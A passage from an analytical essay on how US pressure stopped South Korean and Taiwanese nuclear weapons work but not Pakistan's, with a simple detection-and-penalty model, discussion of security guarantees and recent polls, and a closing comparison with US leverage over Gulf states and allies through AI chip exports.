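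Lanoszka objects that Taiwan continued its program after its leaders knew what they risked. The Symington Amendment took effect in August 1977, and within a year the Americans found what he calls a secret enrichment program at the Chungshan Institute. That example is weak because the 1977 agreement had not clearly covered the work. The hidden separation plant of the 1980s is much stronger evidence. By then the laws were in force, Taiwan had been through several confrontations with Washington, and it still needed American fuel and weapons. Under Miller's two conditions, Taiwan would not be expected to attempt such a plant.

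Those conditions leave out the chance of getting caught. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the Saunders collection, explains Miller's theory by comparing it with speeding. Drivers slow down if they expect the police to catch them and the fine would hurt. Taiwan's leaders had every reason to think punishment would hurt, but they may well have thought nobody would catch them. They did not know that INER's deputy director was reporting to the CIA.

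### How much credit does coercion deserve?

Lanoszka ranks economic and technological leverage as the best tool the United States had, well above threats to the alliance, and he accepts that it worked in South Korea. But he argues that other scholars make the result look easier and more complete than it was.

He argues that stopping a program is harder than preventing one. A government that has started one has already weighed the risks and accepted them. It has a budget for the work, and scientists and officials who want to continue. The patron also has to deal with the fear that prompted the program, often after its own decisions have made that fear worse. South Korea was an easy case by this standard. Its warhead project was young and doing badly, and it had not yet built a reprocessing plant, so Park had less to give up than Taiwan did in 1988.

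France shows how much economic dependence matters. It was also an American ally and feared that the Americans would not risk their own cities to defend it. But it did not rely on American technology or money in ways that Washington could exploit, and it built a fully independent arsenal. Britain also built a bomb but came to depend on the United States for the means of delivering it, which tied part of its nuclear force to American decisions.

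Another explanation is Park's domestic politics. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that he gave up the bomb to protect South Korea's export economy, since his hold on power depended on growth. Lanoszka replies that a leader who put growth first would not have started a weapons program at all. But Park could have hoped to have both growth and the bomb as long as the program stayed secret or the Americans tolerated it, and then chosen growth when they forced him to choose. Solingen's argument fits with the argument about dependence, because a patron can threaten an economy that needs foreign credit and markets.

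Washington had to find Taiwan's hidden plant before it could punish Taiwan for it, so Lanoszka gives intelligence most of the credit for stopping the program. But finding the plant would have achieved little if Taiwan had been able to continue despite US pressure. Pakistan was able to continue, even though the Americans knew about its enrichment plant for years before it produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

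### Suppliers and successors

Part of the apparent success of US coercion came from suppliers refusing to sell. Even a government willing to bear the threatened penalty cannot use a plant that nobody will deliver. France withheld permission for the South Korean plant before Seoul gave up the project, and West Germany made its own company withdraw from Taiwan in 1973. According to Lanoszka, the Belgian firm that was to help South Korea make plutonium fuel ended its contract in November 1977.

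Two of the reviewers in the Saunders collection, Jayita Sarkar and Julia Macdonald, think Miller pays too little attention to the role of the exporters. The exporters were forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same years that Congress was passing its sanctions laws, and Macdonald points out that the effects of the two are hard to separate. In the Korean and Taiwanese cases they were probably not separate at all, because American diplomats persuaded several suppliers to refuse sales, and each refusal made the client more dependent on what the United States was still willing to sell.

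Changes of leader explain less. Park suspended the South Korean bomb project three years before he died, and the secret plutonium experiment came after his death, so the sensitive work did not depend on one man. In Taiwan, Chiang's death in January 1988 affected when the United States made its demands, and meant that it made them to Lee Teng-hui, a new president who had not built his career on the program. Lee may have found the program easier to close than Chiang would have, although Chiang had also given way each time he was caught.

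Australia is a clearer example of a new government changing nuclear policy. Prime Minister John Gorton wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and his government signed the NPT without ratifying it. The Labor Party took office at the end of 1972 and ratified the treaty. The party considered a weapons program too expensive when it wanted to pay for universal health care and free university education, and Lanoszka finds no sign that American pressure played a part. In Pakistan, by contrast, the army overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977 and later hanged him, but his successor, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, continued Bhutto's nuclear program.

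### When does hiding pay?

A simple model, which is the author's own illustration, helps to compare these explanations. Suppose that secret nuclear work is worth B to a client. The patron finds it with probability p, and having found it, carries out its threat with probability c. If it does, the client loses D. A client that weighs these things coolly will hide work when

B > p × c × D

If B is 20, c is 0.5 and D is 100, in arbitrary units, the expected penalty is 50 × p, so hiding the work is worthwhile if p is below 0.4. If the client defies its patron openly, p is 1 and the expected penalty is 50, which exceeds the work's value of 20. The same government can therefore give way whenever the Americans confront it and start again whenever it thinks they are unlikely to notice. Taiwan behaved much like this between 1973 and 1988.

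The longer a project runs, the more likely the patron is to discover it. If the patron has a one-in-ten chance of finding the work each year, it has a 41 percent chance of finding it within five years, just over the limit. A plant that takes many years to build is therefore a bad risk even when detection in any one year is unlikely. An experiment that lasts two months, like South Korea's in 1982, is much safer. The limit is lower if discovery also ends the project, because the client then loses the value of the work as well as suffering the penalty. With the same numbers, hiding would be worthwhile only if p were below about 0.29.

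The client's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Open inspections raise that estimate and may discourage work before it begins. An informant whom nobody suspects makes detection more likely without changing the estimate, so Chang Hsien-yi could help the Americans catch Taiwan but could not deter it. This may be why a government with so much to lose had taken its program so far by 1988.

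These terms can also express Lanoszka's paradox. Suppose the patron threatens to end the alliance, which raises D from 100 to 150. If the threat also frightens the client enough to raise B, the value it places on a bomb, from 20 to 40, hiding is worthwhile up to a p of 0.53, and the threat has made secret work more attractive. Threatening a reactor loan does not have this drawback, since losing a power station does not increase a country's need for a bomb. Gerzhoy argues that the patron must also promise to stay if the client obeys, which should keep B from rising.

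The model simplifies by treating a government as one person, when South Korean ministries disagreed about the bomb and Chiang may not have controlled all of Taiwan's program. It also treats c as fixed. In practice, the patron decides whether to carry out its threat after it has found the work, and that decision depends on what else it wants at the time. American policy towards China gave Washington a further reason to stop Taiwan's program, whereas its other goals in Pakistan conflicted with stopping the program there.

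### Pakistan's French plant

Bhutto started Pakistan's weapons program in January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war to India and East Pakistan broke away as Bangladesh. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the danger more urgent. The United States had been friendly to Pakistan for most of the period since the 1950s, but it had cut off arms to both sides in the 1965 war and had not fought for Pakistan in 1971. It had no garrison in Pakistan that it could threaten to withdraw, and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

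Pakistan bought its reprocessing plant from Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, the firm that was also selling one to South Korea. The French and Pakistani governments signed their agreement on the sale in March 1976, two months after Seoul had given up its own purchase. In August Kissinger went to Pakistan and offered to sell it A-7 attack aircraft if it cancelled the deal, but Bhutto refused.

The Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1977. Under American pressure, France reconsidered its sale of the plant, as it had the Korean sale, and withdrew in 1978. Washington then resumed aid. Saunders and colleagues list the sanctions of 1977–78 among the notable failures, which is correct if the aim was to stop the weapons program. The sanctions did coincide with Pakistan's loss of the plant, though France's decision made that loss certain.

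Offers of rewards worked no better than penalties on Pakistan. Miller concludes that rewards generally work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe, another reviewer, suggests that Pakistan had no reason to stop its program in exchange for the rewards because it expected to receive them either way. South Korea could not assume the same about the Kori-2 loan, because a congressional committee was watching it.

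### Why Pakistan turned to uranium

Pakistan had begun work on enrichment before France withdrew. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. He returned home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. In 1976 the government put him in charge of a separate project, and he built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

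A gas centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The gas that contains the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them in turn. The same process makes reactor fuel and, if repeated enough times, uranium for bombs.

The centrifuge route avoided the two points at which outsiders could most easily stop a plutonium program. Centrifuges use natural uranium, so Pakistan did not need used fuel from a reactor. The IAEA inspected the fuel at Pakistan's only power reactor, which was Canadian, and Pakistan could not take any without a high risk of discovery. Pakistan also did not have to buy a complete plant, a sale that a foreign government would have to approve. Its agents could buy valves, special steel and electrical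 equipment from many European firms, and export rules at the time covered whole centrifuges better than their parts.

Seoul and Taipei had no such shortcut in the 1970s. CIA analysts thought plutonium was the easier route for South Korea, and neither country is known to have had an engineer with Khan's access to a working commercial design. Refusing to sell them reprocessing plants was therefore enough to block them for years, while the same refusal to Pakistan made an alternative already under way there more important. Pakistan also continued to work on plutonium reprocessing in a small laboratory.

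### Sanctions, then aid

In April 1979, after the Americans had learned about Kahuta, Carter cut off all aid except food aid under the Symington Amendment. Punishment was now certain, so c was 1. But D was fairly small, because Pakistan received only modest American aid, bought arms from China and did not depend on American fuel for its reactor. Its wish for a bomb was also strong, because India had recently shown that it could make one. If B is 60 and D is 40, open defiance is the better choice even when detection and punishment are both certain.

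Washington had little left to threaten once it had imposed the penalty on Pakistan. It could still deny South Korea the loan, which Park could save by giving in.

On 24 December 1979 Soviet troops began moving into Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route through which the United States could arm the Afghan resistance. In early 1980 Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on a $3.2 billion package over six years and the sale of forty F-16 fighters, and Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington Amendment. Fuhrmann writes that Washington set non-proliferation aside because it needed Pakistan against the Soviets.

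The new aid made Pakistan more dependent on the United States than it had been in 1979, but it did not give the Americans more control. Pakistani leaders could see that the Americans would hurt their own war in Afghanistan if they stopped the money. Suppose that D rose from 40 to 300 while the chance of a cutoff fell to one in ten. The expected penalty would then be 30, half of what the bomb was worth.

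The evidence doesn't show that Pakistan got the bomb because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Before the invasion, Pakistan had refused the aircraft Kissinger offered, survived one suspension of aid and ignored another for eight months. Longer and broader sanctions might have slowed work at Kahuta, especially if European governments had joined in and stopped the sale of parts. But Pakistan had a stronger motive to build a bomb than South Korea did, and its weaker economic ties would have given sanctions less leverage.

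Pakistan denied that it was building a bomb even while it was receiving US aid. The model does not explain this well, since a client that can defy its patron has no need to hide from it. But Pakistan still had to deceive the European firms and officials who might have stopped its purchases, and it feared an attack on Kahuta. Its denials also helped the White House, because from 1985 the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1989. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify it again and most aid stopped, but by then Pakistan could already build a weapon.

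## Did security guarantees make the pressure work?

The United States promised in a 1953 treaty to defend South Korea, and it kept troops there. It had a similar treaty with Taiwan until the start of 1980. Its promises to Pakistan were looser. The guarantees may therefore help explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave way, but Taiwan accepted the harshest American demands eight years after its treaty lapsed.

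### What a guarantee does

A security guarantee lowers a client's need for a bomb, because the patron's forces already deter the enemy. It also gives the patron something it can threaten to withdraw if the client starts a weapons program. But that threat can confirm the fear that made the client want a bomb.

Guarantees are also hard to believe. Lanoszka points out that no world government can enforce them and that their wording is often vague. The treaty with South Korea commits each side to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves Washington to decide what it will do. A patron has reason not to promise more, since an ally sure of support may provoke a war and drag the patron into it. Lanoszka argues that allies therefore pay most attention to the patron's troops, even more than to any nuclear weapons it has stationed on their soil.

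In Seoul in mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a Korean bomb by giving the country the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. But Carter had recently ordered the American ground troops to leave. The scientist may not have known about these arrangements, as the ambassador believed, or he may have stopped relying on them.

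Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen American allies in NATO had considered it by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The comparison is rough, since many American allies were richer and Moscow controlled its allies more tightly. Still, American protection did not remove allies' interest in a bomb.

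A patron's threat to leave works only if the client still believes that the patron will stay if the client gives up the bomb. Even a weak guarantee can be enough if a bomb would protect the client less. To use invented numbers, suppose a client sees a 70 percent chance that its patron will defend it, and values a bomb without a patron as much as a 50 percent chance of being defended. The client should give up the bomb, unless the threat damages its trust so badly that the 70 percent falls to 40.

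### Reassuring Seoul

President Ford visited Seoul in November 1974 and said he had no plans to reduce American forces in Korea. The next month Park authorised the full warhead effort. Ford had been in office for just over three months, and his assurance did not undo Nixon's troop withdrawal or opening to China. Hersman and Peters write in *Nuclear U Turns* that some people in Seoul also took Washington's apparently weakening commitment to Taiwan as a sign of what would happen to Korea.

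The Americans gave stronger assurances in 1975, after the fall of Saigon. In June Defense Secretary James Schlesinger publicly confirmed that the United States had nuclear weapons in South Korea. He visited Seoul in August and assured Park that American troops would stay. Sneider was just beginning to press the Koreans about the French plant, so Washington was threatening to withhold support for Park's power stations while promising to keep defending his country. It mostly continued to do both until Park suspended the warhead work in December 1976.

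Carter's assurances were less convincing because he gave them while planning to withdraw troops. The Wilson Center's chronology records that his letter to Park in February 1977 affirmed the American commitment but also raised troop withdrawals and human rights. In March he told the South Korean foreign minister that the withdrawals depended on improvements in South Korea's own forces. In September he said he would proceed with them whether or not Congress approved military aid. The next month he asked Congress to let him transfer $800 million in equipment to make up for the departing troops.

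Congress was slow to approve the equipment that Carter had offered South Korea as reassurance. The *Washington Post* had reported in October 1976 that South Korean agents had bribed members of Congress, a scandal that became known as Koreagate. In December 1977 Secretary of State Vance warned that American aid would suffer if Seoul did not show flexibility over the bribery case and human rights. The equipment had become another means of pressure, on issues unrelated to nuclear weapons. In April 1978 Carter revised the schedule for withdrawing the first brigade, and in May he wrote to Park again about preserving the military balance. The Senate approved the equipment transfers in July.

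In November 1978 the United States and South Korea set up the Combined Forces Command, led by an American general with a Korean deputy, to direct the defence of the South in a war. The command gave Seoul better evidence than a written assurance that the Americans expected to fight. It also gave the Americans more influence over South Korea's forces. Lanoszka thinks joint planning of this kind helps a patron restrain its ally.

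Carter suspended further troop withdrawals early in 1979, after American intelligence raised its estimate of North Korea's military strength. He visited Seoul at the end of June and reaffirmed the security commitment, and on 20 July Brzezinski announced that no more combat forces would leave. The official reason was the strength of North Korea's army, so there is little basis for claiming that Park kept the troops by hinting that South Korea might build a bomb.

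In February 1981, two weeks after taking office, Ronald Reagan received Chun at the White House and told him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground forces. Chun closed most of the remaining weapons-related work that year. The best-known American condition for the meeting was that Chun spare Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death, even though the meeting looks like part of a nuclear bargain. Chun commuted the sentence shortly before he travelled.

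The order of events is consistent with reassurance having helped. Park suspended his program while American troops were staying, the missile engineers resumed work after Carter ordered the troops out, and Chun closed the missile project after Reagan promised to keep them in South Korea. But Park and Chun also had other reasons to stop. Despite the assurances of 1979, KAERI started its undeclared enrichment experiment that year, although the experiment may have had no military purpose.

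### Taiwan after the treaty

In December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise Beijing, and he gave Taiwan a year's notice that he would end the defence treaty. Congress responded in April 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the Act, the United States provides Taiwan with arms for its self-defence and regards any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter "of grave concern". The Act does not commit the United States to fight, but if a threat arises, the president must inform Congress and decide with it how to respond.

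Taipei had reason to doubt even the US promise of arms. In August 1982, Reagan said in a joint communiqué with Beijing that he intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, though he privately assured Taipei that he had set no date for ending them. A 2019 Taipei Times commentary questioned whether the Taiwan Relations Act had deterred China and noted that Taiwan lacks the firm US commitments that Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have.

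If the treaty had reduced Taiwan's need for a bomb, its nuclear work should have increased after the treaty ended in 1980. The hidden separation plant and General Hau's 1985 order fit that expectation. However, Taiwan had also tried several times to buy a reprocessing plant while the treaty was in force. NTI finds that the island's expulsion from the United Nations in 1971 and Nixon's trip to China in 1972 seriously affected its security thinking. Taiwan's leaders could see where American policy was heading years before the treaty ended.

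Washington closed Taiwan's program in 1988 even though the treaty had ended. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of Albright and Stricker's book, Taiwan disarmed without settling its conflict with China and without fully trusting the United States to guarantee its survival. Albright and Stricker attribute the result to pressure that Taiwan could not resist, and argue that a patron may have more leverage than it believes. They also acknowledge that few countries face such extreme pressure.

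The opposing view is that American arms sales and the hope of American help in a war still gave Taiwan a kind of guarantee. The two authors' account partly supports this. They describe Taiwan as choosing between relying on the United States for nuclear supply and security and providing for both alone, and they think defying the United States could have made Taiwan's position towards China far worse. Taiwan could have faced that choice only if relying on the United States still offered it some protection.

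Albright and Stricker are right that Washington did not have to solve Taiwan's security problem first. The known terms of 1988 included no new promise to defend Taiwan. But Lee Teng-hui risked losing American support if he refused them, and the bomb was a poor alternative. It was still a year or two away, so it could not protect the island in the meantime, and China might have attacked to prevent it. Even if Lee thought American help was unlikely, he could still have preferred it to the bomb. It is impossible to measure how much this mattered, because refusing would also have deprived Taiwan of the fuel for its power stations.

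### Threats and promises together

Based on a comparison of West Germany and South Korea, Korda advises combining assurances with threats to keep an ally from hedging. Threats are needed to make the ally fear the consequences of hedging, but they don't address its insecurity, so assurances are needed too.

The Korean record fits Korda's rule fairly well. Ford's visit in 1974 offered reassurance without any pressure over nuclear weapons, and Park went ahead with the weapons programme. In 1975 and 1976 the Americans combined reassurance with pressure, and he stopped. Taiwan, which Korda's study does not cover, fits less well. In 1976 and 1977 it had a defence treaty with the United States and faced serious threats to its nuclear supplies, but it later resumed the work. Korda could answer that the American promise was no longer credible by then, since Washington was already seeking closer relations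 with Beijing. But that answer makes his rule harder to test, because any failure could be blamed on unconvincing promises.

A survey published in 2025 tested the effect of abandonment more directly. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy experts and officials in sixteen European NATO countries answered anonymously. Half were serving or former government officials. They first rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated it again for several hypothetical situations, presented in random order.

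| Situation | Average support (1 to 5) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | – |
| The country doubles its defence spending in five years | 2.06 | 8% |
| The US will not defend the country unless it spends more on defence | 2.18 | 15% |
| The US refuses outright to defend the country, or withdraws all its troops | 2.35 | 24% |

Interest in a bomb rose less after a threat that the country could avoid by complying than after a plain announcement that the Americans were leaving. Nearly half of the respondents said the American alliance was the main reason their governments were not seeking nuclear weapons. Yet most of them opposed their country having its own bomb even if the United States refused to defend it.

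These results support the idea that a patron can threaten an ally without driving it to seek a bomb, as long as the ally can keep its protection by complying. But the threat in the survey concerned defence spending, not a nuclear program. The sample was also small and not representative, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage an American withdrawal.

South Korean experts seem more sensitive to abandonment. In an early 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 34 percent favoured nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, 2024). According to NK News, a slim majority of the 175 respondents opposed a bomb. Half of them said they would change their minds if the United States abandoned its commitments, for example if Donald Trump returned to office and loosened the alliance. That would have brought support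 to about 60 percent.

Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the shift does not appear to have happened. A new CSIS survey, published in June 2026, found that strategic elites in South Korea and Japan were still sceptical about building nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). Trump's return has not so far ended the alliance, so the condition in the earlier question has not been fully met. The new survey also found that support in either country could rise quickly if the other acquired a bomb first. CSIS's experts thought this might matter more than a cut in American troops.

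### South Korea's public debate

Park's program was secret, but South Koreans now argue openly about building a bomb. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew worse, and that its technology would let it do so quickly. Cha (2024) calls this the first public remark by a South Korean head of state about building nuclear weapons, but Park had already told the *Washington Post* in 1975 that his country would have to develop them if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

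Washington responded with more reassurance. In April 2023 President Joe Biden and Yoon issued the Washington Declaration, in which Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's obligations under the NPT. Biden agreed to send a ballistic-missile submarine to South Korea and to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group. At the group's sixth meeting, in June 2026, officials reviewed plans for South Korea's conventional forces to support American nuclear missions, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization*. They scheduled a seventh meeting for December, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026). Seoul now has a say in planning, but the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

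The declaration may have briefly reduced South Koreans' support for having nuclear weapons. The East Asia Institute, a research institute in Seoul, regularly asks whether they would support having them if the North Korean threat persists. Support fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent in 2023, after the declaration. It rose to 71.4 percent in 2024, as North Korea and Russia grew closer, and was 69.1 percent in July 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). The 11-point fall is too large to be a sampling accident, but a single poll cannot show that the declaration caused it.

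Other polls give similar totals. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Shifting Grounds* found 68 percent support. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in August 2026 found 65 percent in favour and 30 percent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was 78 percent among voters of the conservative opposition and 60 percent among those of the governing party. It was 58 percent among people who saw no risk that North Korea would start a war, so fear of an attack cannot be the only reason. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament* reports that Gallup's response rate was only 9.5 percent.

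The polls probably overstate how many people would accept the consequences of building a bomb, because the questions, as the newspapers report them, do not mention sanctions or the loss of American protection. Experts, who are likely to have those consequences in mind, are much less supportive of a bomb. American opinion suggests that such consequences could follow. In another KEI survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb, according to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026).

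Washington might find it harder to coerce South Korea today because it is a democracy. In the 1970s, American diplomats could settle the matter quietly with one ruler. Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, argues that threatening a fellow democracy would damage America's claim to lead the democratic countries. The ally could retaliate by restricting American bases or refusing to help against China, and other allies might hedge too. Kelly thinks Washington might therefore accept a South Korean bomb, as it eventually accepted those of Britain, France, Israel and India. His argument is plausible, but the United States also pressured West Germany, which was a democracy too.

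### The understandings of 2025

The United States has since softened its position on the technology it once denied to Park. In 1975 it used a reactor loan as leverage to stop a small reprocessing plant. President Lee Jae Myung and Trump met in October 2025, and in November their governments issued a joint fact sheet in which the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. It also backed a process towards enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel for civilian purposes. The same document covered South Korea's commitment to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, as The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026) explains.

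South Korea does not yet have these capabilities. Under the two countries' civil nuclear agreement, it still needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, much as it did in Park's time. Negotiators held a first round of talks in June 2026 but did not hold the second round planned for July. In October an American official saw opportunities for cooperation on both technologies but said "there are a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

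The submarine project has moved further in Seoul than in Washington. In September 2026 South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). Article 14 lets a government take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. In November the defence procurement agency approved a plan to start work in 2027 and put the first submarine into service in the late 2030s.

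Fuel remains the main obstacle to South Korea's nuclear submarines. South Korea hopes to get it from the United States under a separate military agreement, citing the American and British submarine deal for Australia as a precedent. The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could bring closer scrutiny in Congress. Eliot Kang, a former assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warns that talk of a South Korean bomb may make that scrutiny worse (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

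Albright and Stricker argue that Washington should instead seek South Korea's commitment to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and should tie its relations with allies to such commitments. Their concern is reasonable, because a country that can make its own bomb material can hedge much more effectively than Park could. Helping Seoul might still strengthen its trust in the alliance, and American submarine fuel would give it something new to lose. But if South Korea could also enrich its own reactor fuel, Washington would lose some of the economic leverage that worked in 1976 and would have to rely more on threatening to withdraw its protection.

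## Do countries that rely on American AI chips stand where Seoul and Taipei stood?

No public record shows the United States asking a partner to give up advanced AI, so any comparison with South Korea and Taiwan is hypothetical. Its declared policy is to encourage other countries to develop advanced AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that other countries should build "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity", according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He added that "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" would secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

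Washington's demands on its partners over AI mostly concern China. The closest to an ultimatum is a draft State Department letter that Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described in August 2026. According to a summary of that report in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026), Washington would tell 35 countries that they would lose their place in the American AI coalition if they joined China's. Those governments would have to choose between two suppliers, whereas Park had to give up a technology. The penalty would also be mild. Some of the 35 belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding American framework for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI models, and losing a seat in such a group would hurt much less than losing a power station.

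If Washington one day went further and told a partner to stop developing its own most capable AI models, the nuclear cases suggest four questions to ask. Does the partner depend on Washington for something it cannot soon replace? Would Washington really withhold it? Would the partner be safe and prosperous if it complied? Could anyone detect cheating?

The most obvious thing Washington could withhold is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The most capable models need tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and its main rivals outside China are also American. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign buyers need an export licence and who gets one.

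### The Gulf states and their licences

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia come closest to Seoul's position in 1975, because both have built national plans around equipment that needs American approval. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with American partners and Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Saudi Arabia's plans depend on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

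In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to each of the two companies. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts the number at 400,000 over four years. On either figure, the approval covered less than a tenth of what Humain wanted. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 chips, with much larger deployments from mid-2027.

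Humain has tried to spread its risk. It buys processors from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and networking equipment from Cisco, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). That protects it if one company fails to deliver, but all four are American, so it has no protection if the US government cuts off supply. Humain also works with the French developer Mistral, but Mistral supplies models, not chips.

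The UAE now has better terms than Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight large American companies have been able to import advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence. Other buyers there, including other state-owned companies, still need approval under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). No other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

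The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. They can keep it by becoming American companies before then or by applying again. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners.

The deadline works somewhat like the unsigned loan for South Korea's Kori-2 reactor, because American officials could withdraw the benefit by doing nothing. But the exemption for Emirati government agencies has no expiry date, so the state could keep importing chips after G42's permission lapsed. If G42 became an American company, Washington could regulate it directly and would have less need to threaten the Emirati government.

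### Would Washington cut them off?

At present the United States has strong reasons not to restrict the UAE's access to chips. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes during the American war against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Commerce Department cited that support when it relaxed its chip export rules. In this respect the UAE looks more like Pakistan in the 1980s, when Washington needed its help in a war, than like South Korea in 1975. Pakistan lost most of its American aid soon after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, so the UAE's favoured position may not outlast the need for its help.

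The UAE's financial ties to the United States and the Trump family also make it harder to believe that this administration would cut off the UAE's chips, whatever the motives for the July rule. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Tahnoon also controls G42. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

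A cutoff would also hurt American companies. Microsoft and OpenAI plan data centres in the UAE, and 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Washington could exempt American-run sites, as BIS has done in other rules, but the cutoff would then harm only part of the business.

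Congress helped make the loan threat to South Korea credible in 1975, but it has less say over chips. An analyst quoted by Hancock says Congress has little direct power over exports to the Gulf because the executive branch issues the licences. A Gulf ruler deciding whether a threat is real therefore has to judge mainly what the president wants.

### What compliance would cost

The Gulf states would lose little if Washington demanded only that they stop training their own leading models. They could keep their data centres and still earn money by renting out computing power. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, has said it would move some of its work to Saudi Arabia. South Korea accepted similar terms in 1976, when it gave up the reprocessing plant and kept its power reactors. Closing the data centres would be more like giving up nuclear power altogether, which Washington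 never asked Seoul to do.

A large industrial country could lose much more by forgoing its own advanced AI than South Korea lost by forgoing reprocessing. A reprocessing plant had little commercial value, and South Korea could generate all the nuclear electricity it wanted without one. Capable AI models may be useful in most industries and in the armed forces. According to MeriTalk, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins. An ally that believed him would find it hard to believe it could be safe and prosperous without its own superintelligence.

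Washington could reduce that burden by promising the ally access to American models, just as it offered South Korea enrichment and reprocessing services abroad. The ally would get most of the practical benefit without the ability to build such systems itself. But an American company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a foreign customer within minutes. Such access is therefore closer to reactor fuel than chips are, and an ally would want strong assurances before relying on it.

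### Allies that supply the chip industry

South Korea supplied nothing essential to American industry in 1975. Today Nvidia would have few chips to sell without parts or machines from several US allies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential machines, and Japan produces many of the specialised chemicals used in chipmaking.

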